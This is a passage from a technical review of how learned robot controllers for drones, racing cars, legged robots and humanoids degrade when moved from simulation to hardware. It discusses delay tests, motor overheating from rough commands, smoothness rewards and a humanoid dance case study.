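In another test, they switched the controller on in mid-flight, with the robot spinning in a random orientation, and measured how long the robot took to level itself. Half of the robots were level within 0.7 seconds and 99 percent within 1.5 seconds. The lowest jump they trained for lasts about two seconds in lunar gravity, so a robot would usually have time to level itself if its computer restarted early in the flight.

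### The argument for a cliff

By contrast, Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026) say in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* that racing systems often show "sharp performance cliffs" as delay increases. They reason, plausibly, that a race car runs close to the limit of its tires' grip and so has little force left for corrections. At 20 meters per second, it also travels 20 centimeters during a delay of 10 milliseconds. Errors in the tire model, late position estimates and an overloaded computer can each be tolerable alone but destabilize the car together. Maghsoumi and Fallah add that the longest delays matter more than the average, since one late command in a fast corner may be enough to destabilize the car.

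However, their graph of an abrupt loss of stability is a conceptual illustration, not based on measurements. They compare six earlier racing studies that used real cars and find that some reported timing more thoroughly than others. They recommend that future studies publish curves of performance against delay and the full distribution of delays. They also list graceful degradation as a design goal, so they seem not to regard abrupt failure as inevitable. For now, abrupt failure is a reasonable hypothesis about fast cars near their limits.

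The same paper describes a "performance flip", in which the policy that ranks highest in simulation does worse than its alternatives on hardware. Suppose policy A laps a simulated track in 20.0 seconds and policy B in 20.5, but on the real car A takes 23 seconds and B takes 21. Choosing by simulated lap time would then select the slower policy. Flips typically happen when a policy's simulated score depends on unrealistically smooth physics or perfect sensors.

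A ranking of policies can flip without abrupt degradation, although Maghsoumi and Fallah present the flip as a formal version of it. In the invented example, policy A is just slower on the real car.

He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning*, trained controllers in simple simulators and tested them, unchanged, in more detailed ones. One task was to regulate traffic entering an expressway from eight ramps, and the other was to schedule solar panels, batteries, car chargers and air conditioning as a single "virtual power plant". Neither task involved hardware.

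| Controller | Traffic throughput lost | Power plant cost added |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, not learned | 4.31% | 6.94% |
| Reinforcement learning, direct control | 10.09% | 11.94% |
| Reinforcement learning that sets modes for conventional controllers | 5.35% | 9.23% |
| Language model that sets modes for conventional controllers | 3.82% | 5.62% |

Direct reinforcement learning had the highest throughput of eight methods in the simple traffic simulator but ranked fourth in the detailed one. Its throughput fell by a tenth, but traffic kept moving. He et al. think the conventional controllers transferred well because they calculate each action from the current measurement and so have little to overfit. A trained language model had the best result, so the comparison doesn't show that learning always widens the performance gap between simulators, although the model left the detailed control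 to conventional programs.

In the detailed simulator, direct reinforcement learning still had slightly higher average throughput than the conventional controller, but it let queues on the ramps spill back into surface streets 7.6 times per run, compared with 3.1 for the conventional controller. He and colleagues compared only two simulators per task, so they can't tell whether the loss between them was gradual.

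### How sudden failures produce a smooth curve

Sudden failures in individual runs can produce a smooth curve when averaged over many runs. The standing robot from the control-theory example can recover from a deviation of up to 0.2 meters at full motor strength, and this limit shrinks in proportion to its strength. Suppose each run contains one push, which moves the robot by a distance equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2 meters. At full strength, the robot recovers from every push. At 90 percent strength, the limit is 0.18 meters, so one push in ten makes it fall. At 50 percent strength, half of the pushes do.

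By contrast, a delivery cart might never fall over but move at a speed proportional to its motor strength. At full strength it travels one meter per second. Each run is a trip of random length, up to 20 meters, and counts as a success if the cart arrives within 20 seconds. At 90 percent strength, the cart covers 18 meters in that time and arrives late on one trip in ten.

| Motor strength | Success rate of each machine | Median failed run of the robot | Median failed run of the cart |
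|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | No failures | No failures |
| 90% | 90% | Falls 1.5 s after the push | Arrives 1.1 s late |
| 70% | 70% | Falls 1.1 s after the push | Arrives 4.3 s late |
| 50% | 50% | Falls 1.0 s after the push | Arrives 10 s late |

(A fall here means that the deviation reaches one meter.)

Both machines have the same curve, a straight line from 100 percent down to 50. An operator can see halfway through a trip that the cart is running late. With the robot, the operator gets no warning, because the push itself moves the robot out of the region from which it can recover.

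The slope of the robot's curve also depends on how much the pushes vary. If every push were 0.15 meters, the same robot with the same physics would succeed 100 percent of the time until motor strength fell to 75 percent, and then its success rate would drop to zero. Varied test conditions smooth the curve, and most of the simulated sweeps varied their conditions a lot. Sleiman and colleagues randomized friction, masses and starting positions in their tests, as they had in training. Müller and colleagues froze the computer at random moments. A freeze during takeoff could spoil the jump, but the same freeze may do little while the robot coasts.

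*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) tests what happens when a policy receives wrong information about its own delay, and concludes that two methods "degrade gracefully—never catastrophically". The evidence in simulation is an average score over 12 tasks, which can't support a claim about individual runs. A method could fail completely on a few runs in each task and still have a good average.

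### Tests that add delay

Control theory predicts a sharp limit on the delay a controller can tolerate. *Reflex* (2026) reports the most detailed delay sweep of a learned controller, using a humanoid robot that catches objects. In simulation, the robot caught 88.4 percent with no added delay, 87.2 percent with 20 milliseconds, 83.0 percent with 40 and 72.7 percent with 60. At 120 milliseconds, a longer delay than any in training, it caught 32.3 percent. Up to 60 milliseconds, each extra 20 milliseconds reduced the catch rate by more than the one before, but success did not collapse at any measured step. A miss is also a mild failure, since a robot can miss the object and stay on its feet.

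The real robot's delay falls on the steeper part of this curve. The median time from the camera's exposure to the controller's next command was 69 milliseconds, and the 99th percentile was 94. Training with varied delays helped at every delay tested, though only by 5 to 11 points within the training range. When a controller trained this way was given exact information from the simulator, it succeeded more often with a 60-millisecond delay (91.9 percent) than with none (82.7 percent). It had apparently learned to compensate for a delay, so installing a faster camera might make it perform worse.

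How a delay enters the control loop can matter more than its length. *Homeward* (2026) added a quarter-second delay to simulated manipulation tasks in two ways. When the robot held still while the policy computed, success changed by between −3.7 and +1.2 points. When the robot kept moving and the same policies worked from images a quarter of a second old, success fell by 38 to 70 points. A plan based on an old image starts from a position the robot has already left, so the robot repeats motion it has just made.

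*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hardware test with only one increase in delay. A robot arm moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds, including about 5 for the neural network's computation, even though training had not varied the delay. When the researchers raised the computation time to 60 milliseconds, the arm developed "significant jitter" and performed much worse. They published no success rates for this test.

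*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) reports the most informative hardware test. The researchers added 100 and then 200 milliseconds of delay to a real robot running π0.5, a general-purpose policy that plans a short sequence of movements at a time, and compared several ways of moving from one plan to the next. Their own method makes each new plan continue the motion already under way, and its performance did not decline. When the robot instead paused to wait for each plan, the amount of work it completed fell linearly as delay increased. Two other variants, which averaged overlapping plans, made the robot oscillate so violently under the added delay that its protective stop triggered and the trials could not run.

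The same network on the same robot thus showed no decline, a gradual decline or a violent oscillation, depending on the software that connected the network to the motors. The robot's own safety system detected the oscillation and stopped it. The test doesn't show how much warning the system had, or at what delay the oscillation began. π0.5 learned from recorded demonstrations, so the test didn't examine how a controller performs when it moves from a simulator to a real machine.

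### What would settle the matter

A study has to publish individual runs to distinguish gradual failures from sudden ones that become more frequent. For each run, it should show the machine's motion and motor commands over time, the remaining margin (such as unused motor torque or the distance to the edge of the recoverable region), and the warning time before any failure. The steps in mismatch need to be small near the edge. After a failure, the experimenter should undo the last step and check whether control returns, because it may not return after a subcritical bifurcation.

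Individual runs can show behavior that an average hides. In the robot-arm experiments by Bronars, Park and Agrawal, averaging the runs would have suggested moderate shaking, which hardly ever occurred.

Two hardware experiments with added weight come closer to this standard. In *CLF-RL*, Li, Olkin and colleagues (2025) put a backpack on a G1 and plotted its walking speed with no load and with loads of 1.765 and 3.55 kilograms. A policy trained to shrink its tracking error at a steady rate walked equally well in all three cases. A policy trained with a conventional reward drifted further off course as the load increased, and with the heaviest load it left the walking area and hit a table. This failure was gradual enough that a bystander could have predicted it. But the loads were light, and neither policy came close to falling.

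Sleiman and colleagues increased the weight of the box their robot carried until it failed every attempt. It succeeded in all three attempts at each weight up to 5 kilograms, in two of three at 7 kilograms, and in none at 8. The success rate fell steeply, but the individual failures developed slowly. In the 7-kilogram run for which they published torques, three joints exceeded their rated limits at different times over about eleven seconds, with the waist reaching 116 percent of its limit. At 8 kilograms the robot lifted the box but kept dropping it until its motors overheated and shut down or the experimenters stopped it. A torque display would have shown the overload well before the shutdown, but counting completed deliveries would have given little warning.

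Three attempts per weight are too few to locate a boundary between success and failure. A robot with a true success rate of only 37 percent would still succeed in all three about 5 percent of the time. Neither experiment varied delay. Two hardware tests did, but their published results omit the margins and the time to failure. The tests also increased the delay in steps of about 55 and 100 milliseconds, far more than the three milliseconds that separate swings that settle from swings that grow in the cart example.

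## Laboratory flights of learned drone controllers

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at Boston University used neural networks to control a small racing quadcopter. Their most successful early network followed a pilot's commands about as accurately as a conventional controller, but it made the motors so hot that the researchers had to limit its test flights.

### Neuroflight

In *Neuroflight*, Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros (2019) replaced Betaflight's PID attitude controller with a neural network that has only 1,344 adjustable weights. Betaflight is an open-source flight program popular with drone racers, and PID control is the standard hand-tuned method, which responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The pilot commands a rate of rotation around each of three axes. The network reads the error on each axis and its change since the last reading, and sets the power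 of the four motors up to 2,000 times a second.

An experienced racing pilot flew loops, rolls, flips and dives with the learned controller in gusts above 30 miles per hour. The rotation rate was off by 15 degrees per second on average, compared with 2.8 when the researchers replayed the same commands in the simulator. Part of the mismatch between the simulator and the real drone was large and deliberate, because the researchers had adapted the simulated drone from a different model that weighed three times as much, and the simulator held it at a fixed point where it could only rotate. Judged by tracking error, the controller degraded gracefully, since the error was about five times as large but the pilot kept control through the aerobatics.

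However, *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020), which continued the project, reports that only one of dozens of Neuroflight networks was controllable on the real drone, although the networks performed well in simulation. The developers had to find it by trial and error, using basic flight tests. The published accounts don't describe how the other networks failed or how much warning preceded the failures, and all the flight measurements come from the controllable network.

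Neuroflight's surviving controller also had a problem. The release notes for the final version, *NF1*, list one known issue: "Tight setpoint tracking causes the motors to get extremely hot." Users should therefore not run the controller for long.

### How accurate tracking overheated the motors

Koch and colleagues explain how rapid switching damages a motor. When the command jumps up and down, the electronics keep forcing the motor to change speed, which draws excessive current through its windings. The windings heat up and their insulation can fail. The exposed wires then short-circuit and burn out the motor.

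Switching did no harm in the simulator, whose motor model left out electrical current and temperature. The simulated motor multiplied each command by a maximum speed, and a small control routine brought the rotor to the resulting speed. An earlier version of the training also scored the network only on its rotation error. Koch and colleagues found that this produced something like a PID controller with its gains set too high, which constantly corrects itself.

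They then added a reward for steady commands, and a later version subtracted points for abrupt ones, but the penalty was small. In that version, each motor command is a number from 0 to 1, and the penalty is 100 times the largest change in any command since the previous step. A jump of half the motor's range therefore subtracts 50 points. While the rotation error stays below a threshold, the network also receives 1,000 points times the unused share of motor power, or 700 points per step if the motors average 30 percent. If the network needs violent switching to keep the error below the threshold, it scores far higher by switching.

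Fast switching hardly affects the drone's motion. If the motors twist the drone back and forth f times a second, with a peak angular acceleration of a, its rotation rate swings by only

a/(2πf)

to either side. Neuroflight's switching peaked at about 330 hertz (cycles per second). At that frequency the swing is a hundredth of what the same twist would cause at 3.3 hertz, and the inertia of the propellers shrinks it further. The tracking score depends on rotation rate, so it barely registers the switching.

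In flight tests, the surviving Neuroflight network drew 22.87 amperes on average, compared with 8.07 for a PID controller. Heating rises with the square of the current, so if the current in the motor windings rose in the same proportion, they produced about eight times as much heat. In an earlier ground test, with the motors armed but idling, the network in the original Neuroflight paper drew only 11 percent more current than PID control.

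### Two methods for smoother commands

Mysore and colleagues called their new training method RE+AL. It scores tracking, smoothness and thrust separately, each from 0 to 1, and combines them as a geometric mean:

reward = (tracking × smoothness × thrust)^(1/3)

Because the method multiplies the scores, accurate tracking can't make up for a smoothness score near zero. The network also received more information, including its own last command, and trained on smoothly varying targets like those a pilot would give.

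Every network they trained this way could fly. The oscillation in the motor commands now peaked at about 130 hertz and was much weaker. The average tracking error was 4.2 degrees per second. Because they changed the reward, the inputs and the training targets together, the results don't show which change mattered most.

A few networks still made the drone jerk in roll or pitch when the pilot asked for a large change in turning speed, though the pilot recovered quickly. The researchers also had to stop training early, because networks trained beyond about a million steps often flew worse on the real drone even as they kept improving in the simulator. Preliminary tests suggested that their motor commands became noisier.

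The group's other method, CAPS, acts on the network's commands directly rather than through the reward. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, first looked for the switching in a problem with no noise or complicated physics. A controller sees its distance from a goal and chooses how far to move, so the best rule is to move exactly that distance. Controllers trained with standard reinforcement learning algorithms instead took nearly the largest possible step in one direction or the other. Suppose the largest step is 1 and the controller is 0.3 short of its goal. It jumps to 0.7 past the goal, then back to 0.3 short, and never settles. This problem has no sim-to-real gap, so at least some of the switching comes from the training itself.

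CAPS subtracts two penalties from J, the quantity that training maximizes:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T·L_T − λ_S·L_S

L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖

L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖, where s̄_t is drawn from N(s_t, σ)

Here π(s) is the set of commands the network gives in state s, the double bars denote the distance between two sets of commands, and the λs are the weights of the two penalties. The temporal penalty L_T grows when commands change a lot from one moment to the next. The spatial penalty L_S compares the commands for the actual state with those for a copy of that state with random noise of size σ added, so it grows when a slight sensor error would change the commands a lot.

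All the networks trained with CAPS could fly. They drew 4.86 amperes on average, almost 80 percent less than the Neuroflight network, but tracked the pilot's commands less accurately.

| Controller (flight tests) | Average tracking error | Average current |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 degrees per second | 8.07 A |
| Neuroflight, best network | 5.19 degrees per second | 22.87 A |
| RE+AL | 4.20 degrees per second | 5.86 A |
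| CAPS | 9.28 degrees per second | 4.86 A |

Mysore and colleagues measured the roughness of the motor commands by averaging the frequencies in the motor signal, giving stronger oscillations more weight. With the temporal penalty alone, the commands were very smooth in the simulator but about 20 times rougher in flight. With both penalties, the roughness in flight was 85 percent lower. A likely reason is that sensor noise and unmodeled motion take the real drone into states slightly different from the simulated ones. The temporal penalty limits changes in the commands only along the simulated flights, and the spatial penalty extends that limit to nearby states.

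The same measurements suggest that engineers could have caught Neuroflight's problem before takeoff. Its commands were about eleven times as rough as the PID controller's both in the simulator and in flight. The RE+AL paper nevertheless describes Neuroflight's simulated control as smooth.

### A failure that the score left out

In the table, the Neuroflight network's tracking error is almost equal to that of PID control and well below that of CAPS. The network's error was lower on the real drone than in the simulator (5.19 against 7.30 degrees per second), so by that measure the transfer went well. The PID controller's error also fell, which suggests that the commands in the flight tests were gentler.

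The motors overheated gradually, which was in principle easy to detect. An ammeter would have shown the excess current while the drone was still flying normally, and anyone who touched a motor after landing would have noticed the heat. Without these checks, the first sign in the drone's motion might have been an abrupt failure, with a motor burning out in midair. The researchers stopped before any motor burned out. They published no motor temperatures, so the warning time is unknown.

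An engineer who noticed the switching might try to filter it out, as is common with conventional controllers. Mysore and colleagues tried this with a well-trained network on the distance-to-goal problem. Two types of filter caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. A filter changes how the system responds to commands, in a way the network had never encountered in training. Mysore and colleagues saw similar problems in other tests, so an attempt to fix slow overheating could cause a sudden crash.

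### The same problem since 2025

Researchers still add smoothness penalties to protect their motors. Yu and Lee (2025), in *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control*, trained networks that exploit the symmetry of a quadcopter's motion, so that a maneuver learned while facing north also works while facing east. This sped up training and improved tracking but didn't remove the need for smoothing. They used a temporal penalty, a spatial penalty and a third on the size of the commands, because oscillating motor signals can cause overheating and mechanical failure.

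Rapid switching can also cause a crash directly. *A General Infrastructure and Workflow for Quadrotor Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learns to hover by switching its commands rapidly between zero and full power. The simulated drone holds its height well, but real motors can't speed up and slow down that quickly, so the real drone crashes. The paper gives this as an illustration, without flight data, and calls a reward for continuous commands essential.

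They found a different failure in flight tests of a small quadcopter, which flew a figure-eight at 1.6 meters per second using only its onboard sensors to estimate its position. Outdoors, every flight succeeded in still air, but only a third did in a breeze of 5.5 to 7.7 meters per second, and the tracking error roughly tripled. Training with random simulated pushes raised the success rate to two thirds. The published rates are consistent with about six flights per condition, so they are rough estimates.

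Huang and colleagues attribute the failures partly to how the controller receives its course. The network steers toward a series of points that advances along the figure-eight on a fixed schedule. If the wind holds the drone back, the points move further ahead of it, until the network receives inputs unlike any in its training and its behavior becomes unpredictable. In severe cases the drone crashes. A monitor could track the growing distance, which should give some warning, but the published results don't include the time from the first lag to the loss of control.

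### Swift and the limits of racing

Racing drones fly close to the limits of their motors, with little time to correct an error. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to race at the level of human world champions using only onboard sensors and computing. One network finds the gates in the camera images. Another, trained in simulation with a reward that includes a term for smooth commands, chooses the total thrust and the rotation rates. A conventional PID controller then sets the motors. The smoothness term and the PID controller should both help prevent the kind of switching that overheated Neuroflight's motors.

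Swift raced three human champions on an indoor-sized course with seven gates and won 15 of 25 races. It set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision, four with the opponent and four with a gate. In the other two, it was slower than the opponent.

We can learn little about the sim-to-real gap from Swift's collisions with opponents, because Swift had no information about the other drone. Its collisions with gates are more relevant, but they could have resulted from errors in perception or from flying too close to the edge, which saves time but makes a crash more likely. Human pilots often slow down when they have a clear lead, but Swift always flew for the fastest expected time, so it took the same risks when it was ahead.

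Racing drones can exceed 100 kilometers per hour. At that speed, Swift would travel about 1.1 meters during its reaction time of 40 milliseconds, while an expert pilot's drone would travel about 6 meters in the 220 milliseconds or so the pilot takes to react. Human pilots could continue after a crash if their drone still worked, but Swift had not been trained to recover. Kaufmann and colleagues published motion-capture recordings of the races, which other researchers could use to try to measure how early each collision became unavoidable.

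Swift needed corrections based on real flights. The team recorded about 50 seconds of flight on the track and compared the drone's estimates of its own position and motion with measurements from external cameras. They modeled the errors in these estimates and the differences between simulated and real physics, added both models to the simulator, and trained the policy further.

To test these corrections, the researchers ran Swift in simulation against three controllers that lacked them. One used ordinary reinforcement learning, another added domain randomization, and the third was a conventional controller following a precomputed fastest path. All three could complete the course with simplified physics and perfect sensing. When the researchers made the aerodynamics more realistic or added the recorded sensing errors, none of them finished a lap. Swift finished under every condition, with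 slightly longer lap times.

The conventional controller also suffered this severe loss of performance, so neural networks are not the only controllers that can fail this way. The experiment didn't increase the mismatch in steps, so it can't show whether the loss was gradual. Despite the simulated result, Swift could fly without its corrections. An uncorrected version of its policy, trained with a detailed model of the drone, flew the real track to collect the data, while motion-capture cameras supplied its position.

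The corrections also tied Swift to one track and one set of conditions. Its gate detector relied on the course looking as it had in training, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a change in lighting could make the system fail. The human pilots coped with such changes much better.

### Drone racing after Swift

Learned controllers have since won on hardware and tracks that their developers did not choose. *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里* (张, 2026) reports that MonoRace, a system from Delft University of Technology, beat every other autonomous team and three former human world champions at a 2025 race in Abu Dhabi, reaching 100 kilometers per hour. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) also reports the victory. The organizers supplied the drones and designed the course, so the system had to cope with some mismatch that its developers couldn't remove by building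 their own drone.

MonoRace estimates its position from a single forward-facing camera, motion sensors and a model of the drone, without GPS or external tracking. Its small network commands the motors directly, as Neuroflight's does, and sends commands 500 times a second. Direct motor control has gone from producing one flyable network among dozens to winning races against champions. According to 张, MonoRace's network can adjust quickly while accounting for the drone's physical limits.

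A race victory is good evidence of speed and successful transfer, but weaker evidence about how the controller fails. It shows that the drone survived the runs that counted. 张 gives no figures for crashes during practice, for motor temperatures or for how the drone behaved just before a mistake. A controller that crashed in one run in five could still win a tournament if its other runs were fast enough.

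Races with standard equipment could provide better data. In *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, Brejlová describes an American competition in which every team uses the same drone, with one camera and no GPS, lidar or human pilot. A Czech team finished in the top ten out of thousands. If the organizers recorded and published the failed runs, they could compare many controllers on identical hardware by how often each one crashes and how much its flight deteriorates beforehand.

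## Laboratory trials of legged and humanoid robots

*From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) contains one of the most detailed public records of a learned controller failing on a humanoid robot. It describes how a Unitree G1, which weighs about 35 kilograms, learned a 43-second routine of Awa Odori, a traditional Japanese festival dance, from an ordinary video of a professional dancer. Balancing is hard during the dance because the arms stay overhead for long stretches, which raises the center of mass, and the dancer often stands on one leg.

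### Eleven versions of one dance

Shehata trained eleven versions of the controller, each meant to differ from an earlier one in a single respect, and tried them all on the robot. The safety protocol required a first run with the robot attached to a crane and allowed trials on the open floor only if that run went cleanly. Each version also had a success rate in simulation, measured over ten-second runs that started at random points in the dance. A run succeeded if the robot never strayed too far from the intended motion.

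| Version | Main change | Success in simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First version | 98.3% | Fell within about ten seconds |
| 2 | Better-chosen domain randomization | 98.5% | Finished twice on a foam mat while a person steadied it |
| 3 | Constant errors in the position estimate | 97.6% | Danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor; fell when on one leg |
| 4 | Smaller leg movements | 99.6% | Finished, but visibly unstable |
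| 5 | Smaller leg movements, danced in place | 99.7% | Finished three times in a row; fell at the abrupt ending |
| 6 | A new ending in which the robot stands still | 99.7% | Finished without help; fell on foam |
| 7 | Weight of the robot's new hands included | 99.7% | Passed the crane test and moved to the open floor |
| 8 and 9 | Routine extended to 9 or 10 minutes | 99.7% | Danced for several minutes |
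| 10 and 11 | Smoother long routines | 99.7% | Danced for 9.7 minutes |

The success rate in simulation was between 97.6 and 99.7 percent for every training run that Shehata logged, so it barely distinguishes a controller that fell within ten seconds from one that danced for almost ten minutes. If failures were spread evenly over time, version 1 should have finished the 43-second dance about 93 percent of the time, and version 10 should have finished its much longer routine about 84 percent of the time. On the robot, version 1 fell in all of its recorded trials (at least three), and version 10 finished.

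Shehata also published a table of trial counts, but it is a poor guide to how often the robot fell. It lists no falls for versions 3, 5 and 6, although the paper's descriptions of those versions mention falls. It also counts as full completions the two runs in which a person steadied version 2. For eight of the eleven versions, the table shows only that there was at least one trial. One trial is enough to detect a difference as large as ten seconds versus ten minutes, but not to estimate a failure rate. All the trials used one model of robot and one dance, and Shehata notes that the floor, operator and session varied across versions.

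### Chasing a drifting position estimate

The G1 has to use its own joint angles and motion sensors to estimate how far it has moved, and small errors in that estimate build up. Versions 1 and 2 of the controller had trained with position readings that were noisy but right on average, so they relied on the estimate. If the estimate drifts ten centimeters to the left while the robot dances on the spot, the controller moves the robot ten centimeters to the right to correct an error that doesn't exist. The robot just wanders if it is on two feet, but it can fall if it is standing on one leg.

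For version 3, Shehata gave each simulated run a constant false offset of up to 15 centimeters in position, with similar offsets in orientation and speed. The controller learned to rely less on the estimate, so in simulation it ended up about half a meter from its intended position, and its training score dropped to 35.4, compared with 40.3 for version 2. Despite the lower score, version 3 did better on the robot. It was the first version to dance unsupported for any length of time, and it visibly chased the drift less.

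The floor changed along with the training between Versions 2 and 3, although Shehata calls this a controlled comparison. Version 2's recorded completions were on a foam mat, and foam later made other versions fall. Version 3 danced on a hard floor. The results therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the new training.

The later versions were trained without the false offsets, because Shehata had removed them to export the controller and did not turn them back on. In October 2026, version 10 performed the full 9.7-minute routine without a safety line and finished about 1.5 meters behind its starting point. It occasionally lost its balance and recovered at once, and each recovery left it a few centimeters further back. Shehata attributes this to version 10 following its position estimate wherever the estimate drifts. The weakness that contributed to falls in version 2 produced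 only a slow backward drift in version 10, probably because the edited dance left the robot much more margin.

Robots with conventional controllers have fallen for the same reason. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) describes 33 timed runs by a humanoid with a conventional balance controller, in a scenario based on dealing with improvised bombs. Ten runs ended in falls, and drift in the robot's estimate of its own state directly caused two of them.

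### Settings corrupted on the way to the robot

Another of Shehata's failures was unrelated to what the network had learned. To move a controller from the training computer to the robot, a program saves the network in a file with a list of settings, including each joint's stiffness and damping. Stiffness sets how hard the motor pushes back when the joint is out of position, and damping sets how hard it pushes back when the joint is moving. The robot's software reads these settings and applies them to the motors.

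During training, the simulator randomly varied joint stiffness and damping by up to 20 percent. This technique, called domain randomization, was meant to guard against mismatch between the simulator and the real robot. Under certain conditions, however, the randomized values ended up in the settings of the exported controller file. The file loaded normally and contained the right network, but the robot trembled, veered off course and fell, with no error message. Each new export of the same controller was also unstable, but in a different way.

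A short automatic check can now detect a corrupted file without running the robot, and repairing the file takes seconds and needs no retraining. Shehata checked the files from version 3 onward and reports no further instability of this kind. But none of the checks that existed when the failure first occurred caught it, and the whole mismatch appeared at once.

Errors in transferring a controller seem to be common. *AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tools for training humanoids, part of which was built to prevent "silent bugs" that arise when researchers move policies between systems by hand. For example, the simulator and the robot may list the joints in different orders, so a command meant for the knee goes to the ankle. Invalid values can also make a conventional controller fail. One of Valkyrie's falls happened after invalid values from a failed calculation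 reached its balance controller.

### Foam floors and an easier dance

Shehata reports that every version still fell on foam, except in the two runs where a person steadied version 2. Training had varied the floor's friction and bounciness but always kept it rigid. Shehata describes the boundary as sharp, with controllers failing "reliably and immediately" on foam. He proposes training on simulated soft ground, which nobody had tried for this dance. The trials included hard floors and foam mats but nothing in between, so they can't show whether the robot would have become gradually less steady as the floor got softer.

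The largest improvement on hard floors came from shrinking the dance's leg movements. Shehata scaled them to 50 percent of their original size in version 4 and 30 percent in version 5, and left the arm movements, which give the dance its character, unchanged. The controller then had less to correct and stayed further from states it could not recover from. Each edit took a short script and about two hours of further training. The edits made the performance reliable but did not make the controller more tolerant of mismatch, and they would help little with a robot that has to take full-sized steps.

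With version 5, the robot still fell at the end of the dance, when its software switched to a walking controller while the robot was still moving. The walking controller holds the joints several times more stiffly. A person standing by was able to catch the robot partly because the fall came at a known point in the routine, which is rarely true of falls caused by an unexpected push or a slippery floor. Version 6 brought the robot to a standstill before the switch, which fixed the problem.

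Several versions showed visible signs of trouble. Version 4 was unstable throughout. Version 6 was only marginally stable after Shehata fitted the robot with new hands, which weigh about 0.5 kilograms each, compared with 0.1 kilograms for the originals. In version 8, the robot's stance deteriorated late in the routine. Version 10 drifted further in October than it had three months earlier, and Shehata suspects the robot's calibration had changed.

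However, these signs come from runs in which the robot stayed up. For the runs that ended in a fall, Shehata recorded joint positions and body tilt a hundred times a second but did not report how much time passed between the first sign and the fall. The paper therefore shows that a humanoid near its limits often looks unsteady, but not that it always does so before a fall, or for long enough to act.

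### Friction, rough commands and heat

A second simulator is a common safeguard against surprises on hardware, but it can give the wrong answer. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a six-legged, 32-kilogram robot that keeps three feet on the ground at a time. Its joints have waterproof seals, which increase their static friction, the resistance that a motor has to overcome before the joint moves at all. In the lower-leg joint the friction was still only about 1 percent of the motor's maximum torque, compared with 0.13 percent in a popular four-legged robot. They compared three ways of training:

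| Training method | In a second simulator | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Usual randomization, without static friction | Best of the three | Walked backward, but fell when walking forward |
| Model of the motors, fitted to data from the real robot | Failed | Walked forward unsteadily; could not climb stairs |
| Randomization that included static friction | Jittered and jumped, but climbed stairs | Walked steadily and climbed stairs |

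The policy that looked best in the second simulator was the only one that could not walk forward on the real robot. Maghsoumi and Fallah call this kind of reversal a performance flip. The second simulator also left out the friction, so it could not reveal the problem. In another training method, Hu and colleagues added the friction in small steps. With the resulting policy, the real robot shook so badly that it had difficulty standing still.

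Zhao and colleagues trained policies for five skills, most of which they demonstrated on one or both of two humanoid models. They name mismatches between simulation and reality in the motors and ground contact as a main cause of failure during development, along with policies too aggressive for real motors to follow. They also warn that strong damping in simulation can hide a policy's abrupt commands and make it look smooth. In one comparison, two policies completed the same dance on a G1, but the one trained without a smoothness penalty made the motors oscillate audibly. The hardware results are demonstrations, with no count of falls or failed attempts.

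Heat also limits humanoids, and it builds up gradually. In *FALCON* (2025), a simulated humanoid carried more than 3 kilograms in each hand. The real robot could carry only about 2 kilograms per arm because its motors, particularly at the wrists, overheated when they held a high torque for long. The simulator limited the motors' torque but did not model their temperature. The same robot could pull a heavy cart, which needs only short bursts of effort. *ASAP* (2025), a study of jumps and other agile movements, reports overheated motors and two G1 robots "broken to some extent" during the experiments.

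A gradual change can cause sudden failures. *ToddlerBot* (2025) describes a 3.5-kilogram humanoid that stepped in place for up to 19 minutes without falling. As its motors warmed beyond the range of conditions covered in training, the robot fell more and more often. An operator could have used motor temperature to decide when to stop the session, but not to predict which step would end in a fall.

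Protective electronics can also activate with little warning. In *OmniXtreme*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to do flips and breakdancing. When a limb brakes hard, its motor briefly acts as a generator, and the surge can trigger the robot's overcurrent protection, so they added a training penalty for excessive braking power. The cutoff protects the motor, but during a flip it is likely to make the robot crash, even if the controller was following the motion well.

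### Why small errors become falls

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) give two reasons why walking robots are so sensitive to mismatches between simulation and reality. First, their limbs are long chains of joints and their base isn't fixed to the ground, so small discrepancies affect the balance of the whole body. Second, small errors in a simulator's model of friction or ground stiffness change the forces on the feet and the timing of the steps. A one-degree error in a joint of a bolted-down robot arm would leave its gripper slightly to one side of its target. In a standing robot whose center of mass is 0.65 meters above its ankles, a one-degree error at the ankles shifts the center of mass by about 1.1 centimeters, and gravity then pulls it further.

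To start its dance on stage, the robot had to switch from the manufacturer's walking controller to Shehata's, which its built-in software allows only after the motors have gone limp for a moment. In one early, failed experiment, the new controller caught the robot and held its joints still with the ankle stiffness from its walking settings, but the robot slowly collapsed under its own weight.

An ankle that holds a fixed position works like a spring. When the robot tilts, the ankles push back in proportion to the tilt, but gravity pulls it further over, also in proportion. The robot stays up only if the ankles push back harder:

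k > m·g·h

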